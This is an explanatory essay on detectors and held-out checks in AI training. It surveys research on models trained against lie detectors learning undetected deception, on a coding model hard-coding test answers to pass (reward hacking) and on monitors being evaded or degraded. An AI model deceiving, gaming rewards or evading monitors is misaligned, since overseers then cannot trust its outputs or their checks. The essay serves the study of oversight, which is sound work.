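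Exploration also mattered. DPO used the same prompts and labelled pairs, but the model never generated new replies during training. The model's deception rate stayed under 25% at realistic detection rates and rose gradually as the detector got worse. In one example, with a detection rate of 82%, the trained model lied in 15% of its replies, although the simulated reviewers would have preferred the lie in about 23% of pairs.

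The third factor was the penalty on the model's KL divergence from a reference model. At a detection rate of about 68%, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in roughly 90% of replies, and deception fell towards zero as the penalty grew. At a detection rate of about 91%, the strength of the penalty made much less difference. The penalty keeps the model near its starting point, so it can only preserve honesty that the reference model already has.

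A more accurate reward model made the problem worse. In one comparison by Cundy and Gleave, the detector had to catch around 60% of lies before a model trained with the ordinary reward model became mostly honest. That rose to around 75% when they gave the reward model the true values instead of noisy choices between pairs. Developers generally want accurate reward models, but here the more accurate one also reflected more accurately which lies the detector misses.

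GPT-4o classified the final replies as deceptive or not, and it agreed with human labels 91% of the time. The flags that shaped the training came from a different detector, so these deception rates are better evidence about behaviour than the toxicity rates in Gemma-3-1B. But the reviewers were simulated with a formula, and the lies all came from one dataset, in which the prompt always contained the facts that the lies contradicted.

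Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90%, a strong penalty for diverging from an honest model, and methods like DPO that limit exploration. But to catch more than 99% of lies, their detector had to flag over 10% of truthful replies.

### Larger models and unfamiliar data

A larger model gives the probe clearer information about lying, but it may also be better at learning what the probe misses. The first study found no clear trend between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues extended the test to Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with up to 32 billion in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026). They adjusted the penalty during training to hold the divergence near 0.15 at every size, because a fixed penalty would have let some models change more than others.

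At a detection rate of 99%, undetected deception fell from 34% of replies in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 14% in the largest. The downward trend held for Llama at detection rates of 80% and above, even after excluding the largest model, which was trained only once per setting. For Qwen, the trend was clear at 90% and 99% but absent at 70% and below.

To compare runs, Hollinsworth and colleagues counted a lie as undetected unless the probe scored it above 0.999. In the 2025 study, that cut-off caught about 80% of lies, so the 14% may include lies that the stricter detector used in labelling would have flagged.

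Some of the improvement with scale comes from where the models started. The larger models were less deceptive before reinforcement learning began, and the divergence penalty kept them near that starting point. But at detection rates of 80% and below, their reward models had a stronger preference for undetected lies, so the trend does not mean that larger models are worse at exploiting the detector. In a statistical analysis, the starting rate of deception and the reward model's preference for undetected lies usually had effects of similar size on the final rate. If a large model already lied often when training began, these results would be much less reassuring.

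False alarms were a bigger practical problem. At a detection rate of 90%, a detector trained on DolusChat wrongly flagged 0.3% of truthful replies for Llama and 1.9% for Qwen. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained detectors on other collections of true and false statements and applied them to DolusChat, the detectors wrongly flagged 3.7–14% of truthful replies for Llama and 43–67% for Qwen. With Qwen, the expensive reviewers would have to read about half of the truthful replies, which defeats the purpose of the scheme.

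A change in the source of the text could cause the same trouble even when the topic stayed the same. At high detection rates, a detector trained on other models' replies flagged more than half of the truthful replies written by the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Training the detector on the model's own replies mostly fixed this. The engineers should likewise train any rudeness probe on their chatbot's replies, not on a public collection of rude comments.

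A cheaper version of the scheme drops the reviewers and treats every flagged reply as bad. In the scaling study, it did about as well as the full version, with 10–20% undetected deception at detection rates of 90% and above. But every false alarm in this version punishes the model for telling the truth, which may be why, in an early test of it by Cundy and Gleave, one model trained at a detection rate of 95% lied much more than those trained at slightly lower rates.

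Neither study measured how the training affected the model's general abilities. Both used lies that anyone could find by comparing the reply with the prompt. Hollinsworth and colleagues expect a monitor that reads the text to outperform a probe on such lies. Probes would be more useful for lies about things the reader can't see, which neither study tested.

### Using the score without training on it

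A detector can improve a model's output without changing the model's weights. When the Stanford probe picked the best of 16 attempts at each puzzle, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 67.0%, although the same probe had ruined the model when used as a reward. In selection, the probe can only choose among answers the model already gives, and the model never adapts to the probe.

The engineers could do the same by having the chatbot write several replies to each complaint and sending the one with the lowest rudeness score. This takes more computation per reply, and with too many candidates, the selection would start to favour replies that the classifier scores as less rude than they are. If the selection causes problems, they can switch it off and still have the original chatbot.

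If that is too expensive, ranking pairs is a sensible way to start training. Rudeness is visible in the text, so the engineers don't need a probe and have no reason to pass a gradient through one. They could use the classifier to rank pairs of replies the chatbot already wrote, have people check a sample of the pairs, and remove those in which the preferred reply is merely shorter or free of swearing.

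If they use reinforcement learning instead, any probe should run on a fixed copy of the original chatbot, and a penalty should keep the trained chatbot close to the original. They should also have people read new replies every ten or twenty steps, and stop training when the score keeps improving but the replies don't.

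## Hold detectors back and check that they still work

The rudeness classifier's score guided the change, whether the engineers ablated a neuron or trained the chatbot, so they need evidence that does not come from that score. They can run the same classifier on new complaints, or score the replies with a held-out detector, which played no part in choosing or training the change. People easily confuse these two checks.

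Testing the chatbot on new complaints corrects for luck in the test prompts, but not for the classifier's blind spots. A held-out detector can catch sarcasm that the classifier misses, if it doesn't share the same blind spot. It can't correct for luck in the replies, because if the chatbot happened to answer the test prompts more civilly than usual, any competent detector will give those replies good scores.

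In the earlier example with 1,000 candidates, the best one showed an improvement of 4.6, of which 2.3 was real and 2.3 was error. Suppose a quarter of the error's variance is luck in the replies and the rest comes from the detector's blind spots. The four possible checks on the winner would then give, on average:

| Check | Improvement shown |
|---|---|
| Same detector, same replies | 4.6 |
| Same detector, new prompts | 4.0 |
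| Unrelated detector, same replies | 2.9 |
| Unrelated detector, new prompts | 2.3 |

Only an unrelated detector on new prompts gives the real figure.

### When two detectors share errors

Few detectors are completely unrelated. Let the held-out detector's score be S′ = T + E′, where T is the same real improvement as before and E′ is the new detector's error. Suppose E′ varies as much as E, the selection detector's error, and the two have a correlation of r. The engineers picked the winner for its high S, so its E is about 2.3, and its E′ is on average r times that. In general:

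expected S′ given S = S × (var(T) + r·var(E)) / (var(T) + var(E))

| Correlation of errors, r | Shown by the held-out detector | Real improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.4 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.8 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

At r = 0.8, the held-out detector shows 90% of the improvement, though only half of the total is real. Using ten such detectors wouldn't help, because each would give about 4.1 and so would their average.

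The engineers can't work out r by comparing the two sets of scores. In this example, the two detectors' scores have a correlation of 0.9 across the 1,000 candidates. The correlation would also be 0.9 if the detectors' errors were unrelated but much smaller, with var(T) = 1.8 and var(E) = 0.2. In both cases the winner scores 4.6 on the detector used to select it and 4.1 on the held-out detector, but the real improvement is 2.3 in the first case and 4.1 in the second.

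Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a general version of this. Suppose the true quality of a reply rises by some amount and every detector's error on it falls by the same amount. Every score stays the same, so nothing computed from the scores alone can reveal an error that all the detectors share, including the detectors' disagreement, which people often take as a warning sign. Detecting a shared error requires outside evidence, such as human labels or a program that checks answers.

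With labels for a few hundred replies, the engineers can calculate each detector's errors and correlate them. But if the labels come from one careless rater, the rater's mistakes enter both sets of errors and make r look too high. Afrin and Shihab's remedy is to measure each detector's errors against a separate, independent set of labels.

A partial check needs no labels. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, ask two models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. Exactly one of these claims is true, so a model that accepts both is wrong about one of them, and two models that both do so share the error. The engineers could ask two judge models whether reply A is ruder than reply B, and then whether B is ruder than A.

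This gives only a minimum, because two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one look exactly like two models that are right. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers. With probes in place of written answers, it caught between 5% and 77%.

### Where shared errors come from

Chatbot developers ran into shared errors when they began to train on reward models. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic trained two reward models on separate parts of their preference data, then used one to train a chatbot and the other to measure the result. The two scores diverged as training continued. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that this gap may understate the problem, because both reward models started from models pretrained on the same text.

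To test how much pretraining matters, they pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, in each of three sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of text each one saw. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, producing 25 reward models per size. These 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

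They then used one reward model to pick the best of several outputs and the others to score its picks. Reward models that shared the first model's pretraining gave the picks higher scores than those with different pretraining did. A held-out detector built on the same base model as the selection detector would therefore have exaggerated the improvement, even though it was trained in a separate run and its accuracy looked the same.

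Averaging several reward models helped somewhat. A larger reward model scored the chosen summaries above unselected ones 85.3% of the time when a single reward model was used to choose them, 87.3% when the average of five that shared their pretraining was used, and 90% when the five didn't share it.

But all five reward models shared some errors. In the human preference data for a chatbot, about 8% of both the preferred and the non-preferred replies were lists. After training against the models' average score, the chatbot gave lists in about half of its replies. Summaries doubled in length under the same kind of training.

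Eisenstein and colleagues also found a problem with their own grader, the larger reward model, which was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones. PaLM 2, a Google model that was not trained on these data, detected more cases in which heavier training made the output worse. A developer who held back only the larger reward model could have missed some of that decline.

Later work supports this result. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging more and more reward models removes their independent errors but leaves any bias they share. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on the combined judgement of several evaluators got better at school mathematics and then worse, while the evaluators' reward kept rising. The same thing happened with a single evaluator.

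*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports that models' errors correlate more when the models share a developer or base architecture. Errors also correlate more between models that are individually accurate, so the best available judges may be less independent of one another.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independence such a panel has. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the panel carries as much information as this many independent judges:

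k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. On the 319 items where they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time.

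Kohli counted any answer that differed from the human majority's as an error, and a third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable minority readings. This probably doesn't fully explain why the judges erred together, because their independence was similarly low on three other sets of questions, including one in which they compared two replies.

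Gorbett and colleagues tested two other ways of getting variety, using 15 open models on five sets of true and false claims. They measured how often two models accept the same false claim, which depends on each model's error rate and how correlated their errors are. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, both will accept 0.5% of them if their errors are independent, and 5% if the first model also accepts every false claim the second accepts.

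Reading activations with probes instead of using written answers cut joint acceptance from 13.3% to 9.1%. The whole gain came from the probes' greater accuracy, since their errors were no less correlated (0.28, against 0.25 for written answers). Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation for one kind of probe from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For another kind of probe, joint acceptance rose slightly.

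A held-out detector should therefore differ from the selection detector in its training data, the source of its labels, its architecture (including its base model), and what it reads. Using a different brand of model, or a probe in place of a text classifier, is not enough by itself. The source of the labels is easy to overlook. For example, Wehner and Fritz's held-out toxicity probes were trained on labels from the same classifier as the probes they were checking.

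If the rudeness classifier was trained on online comments and takes only the chatbot's reply as input, the engineers could hold back another developer's judge model and give it the whole conversation and their written definition of rudeness. They could also train a probe on a frozen copy of the original chatbot, using pairs of civil and condescending replies that their staff wrote, and hold that back too. These differences make a low r more likely, but the engineers still need labels to measure r.

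### Evaded or degraded

A detector that was independent at the start may not remain useful after training. It can be evaded, meaning that bad cases get lower scores than before, or degraded, meaning that it can no longer separate bad cases from good ones. A 2026 study by Aether Research, an AI safety group, measured these two failures separately.

The study measures separation by d′, the distance between the average scores of bad and good cases, in standard deviations:

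d′ = (average score of bad cases − average score of good cases) / standard deviation

If both groups' scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, d′ also determines the AUROC. Take one bad case and one good case at random. The difference between their scores averages d′ standard deviations and has a spread of √2 standard deviations. The chance that it is above zero is therefore:

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

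Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point x standard deviations above its mean. A d′ of 3.75 gives Φ(2.65) = 0.996, a d′ of 1.25 gives Φ(0.88) = 0.81, and a d′ of zero gives Φ(0) = 0.5.

Suppose a held-out rudeness probe scores rude replies 8 on average and civil replies 2, each with a standard deviation of 1.6, and the engineers flag every reply that scores above 5.

| | Average, rude | Average, civil | d′ | AUROC | Rude replies flagged | Civil replies flagged |
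|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8 | 2 | 3.75 | 0.996 | 97% | 3% |
| Evaded, not degraded | 4 | −2 | 3.75 | 0.996 | 27% | 0% |
| Degraded, not evaded | 8 | 6 | 1.25 | 0.81 | 97% | 73% |

In the evaded case, most rude replies go unflagged, and the engineers might think the rudeness had gone. Moving the cut-off from 5 to 1 is enough for the probe to catch 97% of rude replies again. In the degraded case, no cut-off works well. A cut-off of 7 would miss 27% of the rude replies and still flag 27% of the civil ones.

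### The Aether experiment

The Aether researchers trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems. The model passed if its code gave the right answer in a test it could see, so it could write that answer into the code without solving the problem. The study calls this a hack. The model received a reward for passing, minus a penalty based on one detector's suspicion score for its output. The researchers tracked the other detectors' scores but did not train on them.

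They used six detectors. Four were monitors built from two language models, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-chat. Each model had one version that read only the final output and another that also read the written reasoning. Claude 3 Haiku was the weaker monitor, with an AUROC of 0.9 on example hacks, compared with 0.99 for DeepSeek-chat. The other two were probes, including one trained on honest and hacked solutions to this kind of problem. Both probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so any change in their scores came from changes in the text.

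The researchers ran the training a few dozen times with different detectors and penalties, including control runs with no penalty. When comparing average changes in the detectors, they counted only runs where more than 10% of answers were hacks at some point.

Most detectors degraded slightly even in the control runs, probably because the model's output shifted as it hacked more. The researchers subtracted this degradation from the other results.

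| Training penalty based on | Effect on the other detectors |
|---|---|
| Strong monitor | Most separated hacks from honest answers better than in the control runs |
| Weak monitor | The weak monitor's other version was evaded; both probes degraded |
| Probe | All four monitors degraded strongly, perhaps more than the other probe did |

Training rarely lowered the strong monitor's average score for hacks, and when it did, the weak monitor's average fell by at least as much. These drops were small, often from 1.0 to 0.9, so it is unclear whether the pattern would hold if a model fooled the strong monitor completely. When training lowered the weak monitor's score, the other detectors' scores fell much less.

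Evasion was more correlated across detectors than degradation was. If that holds generally, many held-out detectors will still separate good from bad after training and will need only a new cut-off.

The detectors degraded much more in one run, where the researchers trained against the version of the weak monitor that read both reasoning and output. The strong monitor that read both fell from a d′ of 3.75 to 1.25, as in the table above. It still gave hacks high scores, but its scores for honest answers had risen. Both weak monitors and both probes fell to a d′ of about zero, so they no longer separated hacks from honest answers. The weak monitors gave hacks very low suspicion scores, while the probes gave high scores to everything.

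The probes flagged too much and the weak monitors flagged nothing, so flag rates alone would have alarmed an engineer in the first case and reassured them in the second. Two of the detectors that lost all their accuracy were probes that nobody had trained against and that worked quite differently from the monitor in the reward.

The evidence is limited to one model in one environment, with few runs for each combination of detectors and wide margins of error. The researchers don't put much trust in any single correlation, and they can't explain why some held-out detectors degraded more than the one in the reward. They also say they could not have predicted whether training against probes would help or harm the monitors. The engineers therefore have good reason to measure whether a held-out detector still works, even when it seems unrelated to the one they trained on.

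### Should anyone train on a model's internals?

Many people who work on AI safety think that some detectors should never be used in training. The best-known version of this view comes from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who in March 2025 called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". He argued that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on how the model reached it or on the tools that reveal this. People need those tools to find out when a model is misbehaving, and training on them would teach the model to hide its misbehavior. Steven Byrnes quotes the argument in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026).

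Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, asks for something narrower. He sees no strong principled reason to allow training on a model's behaviour but forbid training on its reasoning. But he says developers must keep some test of what the model is really thinking, and must not train on that test or on "anything remotely similar to it". He thinks the model's written reasoning is the best candidate for this test. On this view, developers may train on a probe as long as they keep another good test out of training.

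Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues for studying the forbidden technique in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (February 2026). He sees no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs but forbid training on internals, since all training uses an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour. Using internals might even make some goals easier to specify, such as behaving well for the right reasons and not only because someone is watching. He also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as the held-out test that critics want to protect.

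Nanda expects training to take the easiest path. The probe therefore has to be very robust if evading it is the only way to do well on a task, but if the model can do equally well by behaving honestly, the probe only has to make evasion harder than honesty. He worries most about repeatedly retraining a probe during training, since this might produce a model that no probe can read. He thinks that after training against a fixed probe, one can probably just fit a new one.

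Bronson Schoen, a safety researcher, objected that everything depends on having a detector in reserve. Someone who trains on behaviour can still check the model's reasoning and then its internals, but someone who trains on the internals has nothing left to check. He also expects companies to assume that a useful method is harmless until someone proves otherwise. Nanda answered that there are several ways to examine internals, and that other methods may still work where linear probes fail.

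Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz about ordinary language models, but thinks a different design might avoid the problem. In his account of the human brain, beliefs and desires are separate and are learned in different ways. People feel bad when they believe a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain must detect that belief and turn it into a reward signal. The signal changes what people want but doesn't directly change the belief that produced it, so there is no direct pressure to hide that belief.

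He later added the qualification that if a system happens to try a plan that doesn't set off the alarm, the reward will strengthen that plan, even though nothing pushed the system to invent it.

Experiments support part of Mowshowitz's warning. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) took models that comply with harmful requests and trained them by passing a gradient through a probe for harmfulness. When the probe stayed fixed, the models' activations soon moved to its harmless side but the models kept giving harmful replies, so the probe would have misled an engineer who trusted it.

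But when the researchers updated the probes after every training step, harmful replies became much less common and general ability hardly changed. A separate judge model graded the replies, so this result doesn't depend on the probes' scores. New probes trained afterwards could still detect harmfulness. These results are evidence against a complete ban and against Nanda's worry about repeated retraining, at least in models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

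Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, the company behind the hallucination probes, found a different method to be best. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, they used the same harmfulness setting and got less harmful replies for the same usefulness by computing the reward from a frozen copy than by updating the probes continuously. The trained model was also easier to monitor.

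The two results don't directly contradict each other, because "frozen" means something different in each. Libon and colleagues fixed the probe but let the activations it read change with training, and the gradient specified exactly how to change them. Fel and colleagues computed the reward from a copy of the model that never changed.

A frozen copy gives a language model something like the separation Byrnes describes, because the reward changes the model but not the copy that the probe reads. The Aether probes also read a frozen copy, and training against them still degraded the text monitors. The model could still learn to produce text that scored well, which is the possibility Byrnes's qualification allows for.

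Training only on outputs is meant to protect detectors, but it does not guarantee that they will still work afterwards. In the Aether runs, training against the weak monitor degraded the probes, although one version of that monitor read only the final output. Taufeeque and colleagues, who designed this coding environment, found in 2026 that ordinary reinforcement learning could do similar damage with no detector in the reward. The AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66.

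Later posts in this debate replace the ban with conditions, under which developers should avoid passing a gradient through the probe, keep the model close to its original behaviour, use tasks in which honest success is easy to find, and keep some good tests out of training entirely. The experiments support each condition to some degree, but the evidence for the first is mixed because Libon and colleagues passed a gradient through their updated probes and still got better behaviour.

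Kokotajlo's demand for an untouched test holds up best against the evidence. Such a test is needed whether or not training on internals works, because without one nobody could tell whether it had worked. The demand is hard to meet, though, because the Aether results suggest that people are poor judges of which detectors are similar. Schoen's idea of looking one step further back doesn't remove this difficulty, because in the Aether runs the damage spread from text monitors to probes and from probes to text monitors.

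### How many to hold back, and when to look

Kohli's formula gives a rough idea of how many detectors are worth reserving. The table shows how many independent detectors a set is equivalent to at two levels of correlation.

| Held-out detectors | Worth at r = 0.4 | Worth at r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

At a correlation of 0.4, close to what Kohli found for leading models, the fourth to ninth detectors together add less than half an independent vote. The engineers would do better to reserve three detectors that differ as much as possible than to collect nine judge models. They should also report the three results separately. If two detectors show a large improvement and one shows none, averaging them hides the most useful result.

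Passing a held-out detector is much weaker evidence that an intervention works if the detector shares the classifier's blind spots. Suppose one in five of the interventions the engineers might test really makes the chatbot civil. If the held-out detector passes 90% of those and 10% of the others, an intervention that passes has a 69% chance of working. If it passes 60% of the others because of shared blind spots, the chance is only 27%.

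In the Aether runs, detectors tended to degrade gradually, so a few checks during training could catch the problem early. But if the engineers adjust the training every time a held-out detector gives a bad result, they are selecting on that detector too. They can use one of the three detectors at fixed points, say after 100 and 200 steps, and leave the other two until the end. Before training starts, they should write down what result would make them stop. If they change the training because of the first detector's score, they should then count it as a selection detector.

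The same applies at the end. If the finished chatbot fails the last two detectors and the engineers tweak it until it passes, they have no held-out detectors left. Discarding the chatbot and trying an unrelated intervention does less damage, because nothing has pushed the new candidate towards those detectors' blind spots.

The engineers should check each detector's cut-off after every intervention, before they quote a flag rate. They need people to label a sample of the changed chatbot's replies, so that they can compare the average scores of rude and civil replies with the averages before the intervention. If both averages have moved and d′ is about the same, they can set a new cut-off and test it on a second labelled sample. If d′ has fallen sharply, they should stop using that detector's flag rate.

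If the intervention worked, such a sample may contain few rude replies. At a true rate of 5%, 200 replies would include about ten rude ones. With the spread in the earlier example, an average of ten scores is typically off by about half a point, which is precise enough to detect a shift of four points but not one of half a point. The engineers should therefore sample extra replies to the complaints that used to provoke the most rudeness.

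## Train new detectors after the intervention

When a held-out detector gives fewer flags, or stops separating rude replies from civil ones, the chatbot may have lost its rudeness or may only represent it differently. A retrained detector learns from the changed chatbot, so it can find rudeness that has moved. Wehner and Fritz ran this test with their toxicity probes. For the chatbot, the engineers would:

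1. Have the changed chatbot answer new complaints, including many of the kind that used to provoke rudeness, and have people, not the old classifier, label the replies using the written definition.
2. Record the chatbot's activations as it writes each reply, at several layers from the edited one onwards.
3. Divide the complaints into separate sets for fitting, choosing settings and testing.
4. Fit a linear probe and a small neural network.
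5. Fit both again to randomly shuffled labels, as a control.
6. Repeat all this on the original chatbot, for comparison.

A new text classifier would add little, because the labels already show how many replies are rude. A probe can find information that does not appear in the replies.

| Old probe | New linear probe | New neural network | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Works | Works | The information is still there, along other directions |
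| Fails | Fails | Works | The change removed only what linear detectors can use |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The information is gone, or these detectors can't find it |

If the changed chatbot writes too few rude replies to train a probe, the engineers can give it ready-made rude and civil replies and record its activations. But this tests whether the chatbot can recognise rudeness, which even a polite chatbot may need to do.

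### Probes that memorise

A flexible detector can score well by memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this effect in probes that predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and kept it the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be an adverb. A probe can learn these assignments only by memorising each word's tag.

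A small neural network probe got 97.3% of the real tags right and 92.8% of the random ones. A linear probe got 97.2% and 71.2%. Although the two probes did about equally well on the real tags, the neural network's score is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because it did nearly as well on labels with no linguistic meaning.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control always gives it the same tag, so the best a probe can do is memorise each word's tag.

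A newer kind of control keeps more of the real structure. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Copying early states succeeds more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. The control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in another. The engineers could similarly shuffle the labels among replies to the same kind of complaint, so that a probe can't beat the control just by learning that refund requests attract rude replies.

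### An adversary at chance

Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* why a new detector is necessary. They trained an encoder, a network that turns a tweet into a list of numbers, together with a classifier that predicted the tweet's sentiment from those numbers. They also trained a second classifier, the adversary, to predict the author's race from the same numbers, using race labels estimated from location and wording. Training adjusted the encoder to make the first classifier more accurate and the adversary less accurate.

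After 50 passes through the data, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same tweets. It was right 56.0% of the time on the tweets used to check the adversary, and 59.7% of the time on tweets that had played no part in the training.

They repeated this with other attributes and with another main task, predicting whether a tweet mentions another user. The adversary ended within four points of chance each time.

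| Main task | Attribute | New classifier, encoder trained without adversary | New classifier, encoder trained with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The training removed some information, especially about race, but much less than the adversary's score suggested. One likely reason is that the adversary had to learn from an encoder that kept changing, while the new classifier had a fixed one. In the sentiment task, training against five adversaries at once reduced the new classifier's accuracy at predicting race to 54.8%. With ten, the network could no longer learn the main task.

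### Word vectors without a gender direction

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined a popular correction for gender bias in word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words used in similar ways have similar vectors. The researchers who proposed the correction had measured a word's bias by its position along a gender direction, roughly the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she". Their correction set this component to zero for every word that is not gendered by definition, so those words no longer had any bias by that measure.

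Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words most biased toward male and the 500 most biased toward female before the correction. A standard clustering algorithm, given no information about gender, split the corrected vectors into two groups that matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the correction. A new nonlinear classifier, trained on 1,000 biased words and tested on 4,000 others, classified 88.9% of the test words correctly, down from 98.3%. With vectors from a different method, which tries to confine gender to one removable number during training, it classified 96.5% correctly.

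The correction changed each word's position relative to "he" and "she" but hardly changed the distances between other words. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

### Erasure against every linear detector

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) proposed iterative nullspace projection, which removes more directions when removing one is not enough. They train a linear classifier to predict the property, remove the direction it uses, and repeat this on what remains until no linear classifier beats guessing. On word vectors, 35 rounds lowered a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender bias from 100% to 49.3%.

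*LEACE* (2023) gets there in one step. Let x be the activations and let z be 1 if the property is present and 0 if not. The method changes x as little as possible, in average squared distance, while making the two groups' averages equal:

E[x | z = 1] = E[x | z = 0]

This is equivalent to zero covariance between z and every activation. It also gives a guarantee about every linear score w·x + b and every convex loss L (a penalty for wrong predictions, such as squared error or the loss commonly used to train probes):

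E[L(w·x + b, z)] ≥ min over c of E[L(c, z)]

If both groups have the same average activation and the loss is convex, no linear detector has a lower average loss than the best constant score c, which ignores x. A linear detector gives two such groups the same average score. Because the loss is convex, the average loss within each group is at least the loss at that score, so giving every case that score does at least as well.

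For a yes-or-no property, the edit itself has a simple form. Let d be the difference between the two groups' averages, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of x, which must have an inverse. Then:

new x = x − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

Every case therefore moves along the single direction d, by an amount that depends on its activations.

The guarantee covers only linear detectors, because it constrains only averages. Suppose the chatbot has two activations, and its rude and civil replies take these values equally often:

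| Reply | Before erasure | After erasure | Second activation squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude | (1, 3) | (0, 3) | 9 |
| Rude | (1, −3) | (0, −3) | 9 |
| Civil | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Civil | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | 1 |

The averages before erasure are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so d is (2, 0) and the formula sets the first activation to zero. Before erasure, a linear detector that read the first activation had an AUROC of 1. After erasure, any linear score is a multiple of the second activation plus a constant. The reply with a second activation of 3 outscores both civil replies and the one with −3 outscores neither, or the reverse, so the AUROC is 0.5. But a quadratic detector that squares the second activation still has an AUROC of 1. The chatbot's later layers are also nonlinear, so they could make the same distinction.

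Even for linear detectors, the guarantee covers loss but not accuracy or AUROC. In this example, flagging every reply whose second activation is above 2 gives 75% accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that AUROC can also differ from chance when the averages are equal. If four rude replies score 3, −1, −1 and −1 and every civil reply scores 0, both averages are 0 but the AUROC is 0.25. Reversing the sign of the score raises it to 0.75.

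The result can depend on the choice of nonlinear detector. After Ravfogel and colleagues' 35 rounds, a small neural network still identified the words' original gender bias 85.0% of the time, while the type of nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than guessing. Someone who tried only that classifier would have concluded that the information was gone. Ravfogel and colleagues also warn that a property can be unreadable across a whole dataset but still readable within a group, such as nurses. The engineers should therefore try more than one kind of nonlinear detector, and test refund requests and late deliveries separately. Even then, no set of detectors can prove that the property is gone. *LEACE* notes that a network could in principle store information in encrypted form, which no practical detector could read.

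### Retraining the model instead of the detector

A probe can also miss knowledge that is in the weights but does not show up in the activations on the test prompts. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives the example of RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's activations on unwanted topics. Probes find little of the unwanted knowledge in the treated models, but carefully designed prompts can still extract it.

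Deeb and Roger therefore retrain the model itself. They take facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of 20th-century events, and divide them into five groups of 157. They apply an unlearning method to all five, retrain the model on four, and test it on the fifth. If the answers in the fifth group come back, the model must have still held them, because the retraining did not teach them. The recovery rate is:

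accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

When Deeb and Roger set the three methods they tested to preserve other knowledge, the recovery rate for facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in its original training was at least 88% for every method. This overstates the knowledge recovered, because the questions were four-option multiple choice and guessing gets 25% right. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, which is still 79% of the original's margin over guessing.

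They also fine-tuned the model on random birthdays and then tried to remove them. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, not far above guessing. Facts learned in a short fine-tuning run may be easier to remove, so tests on such facts can make an unlearning method look better than it is.

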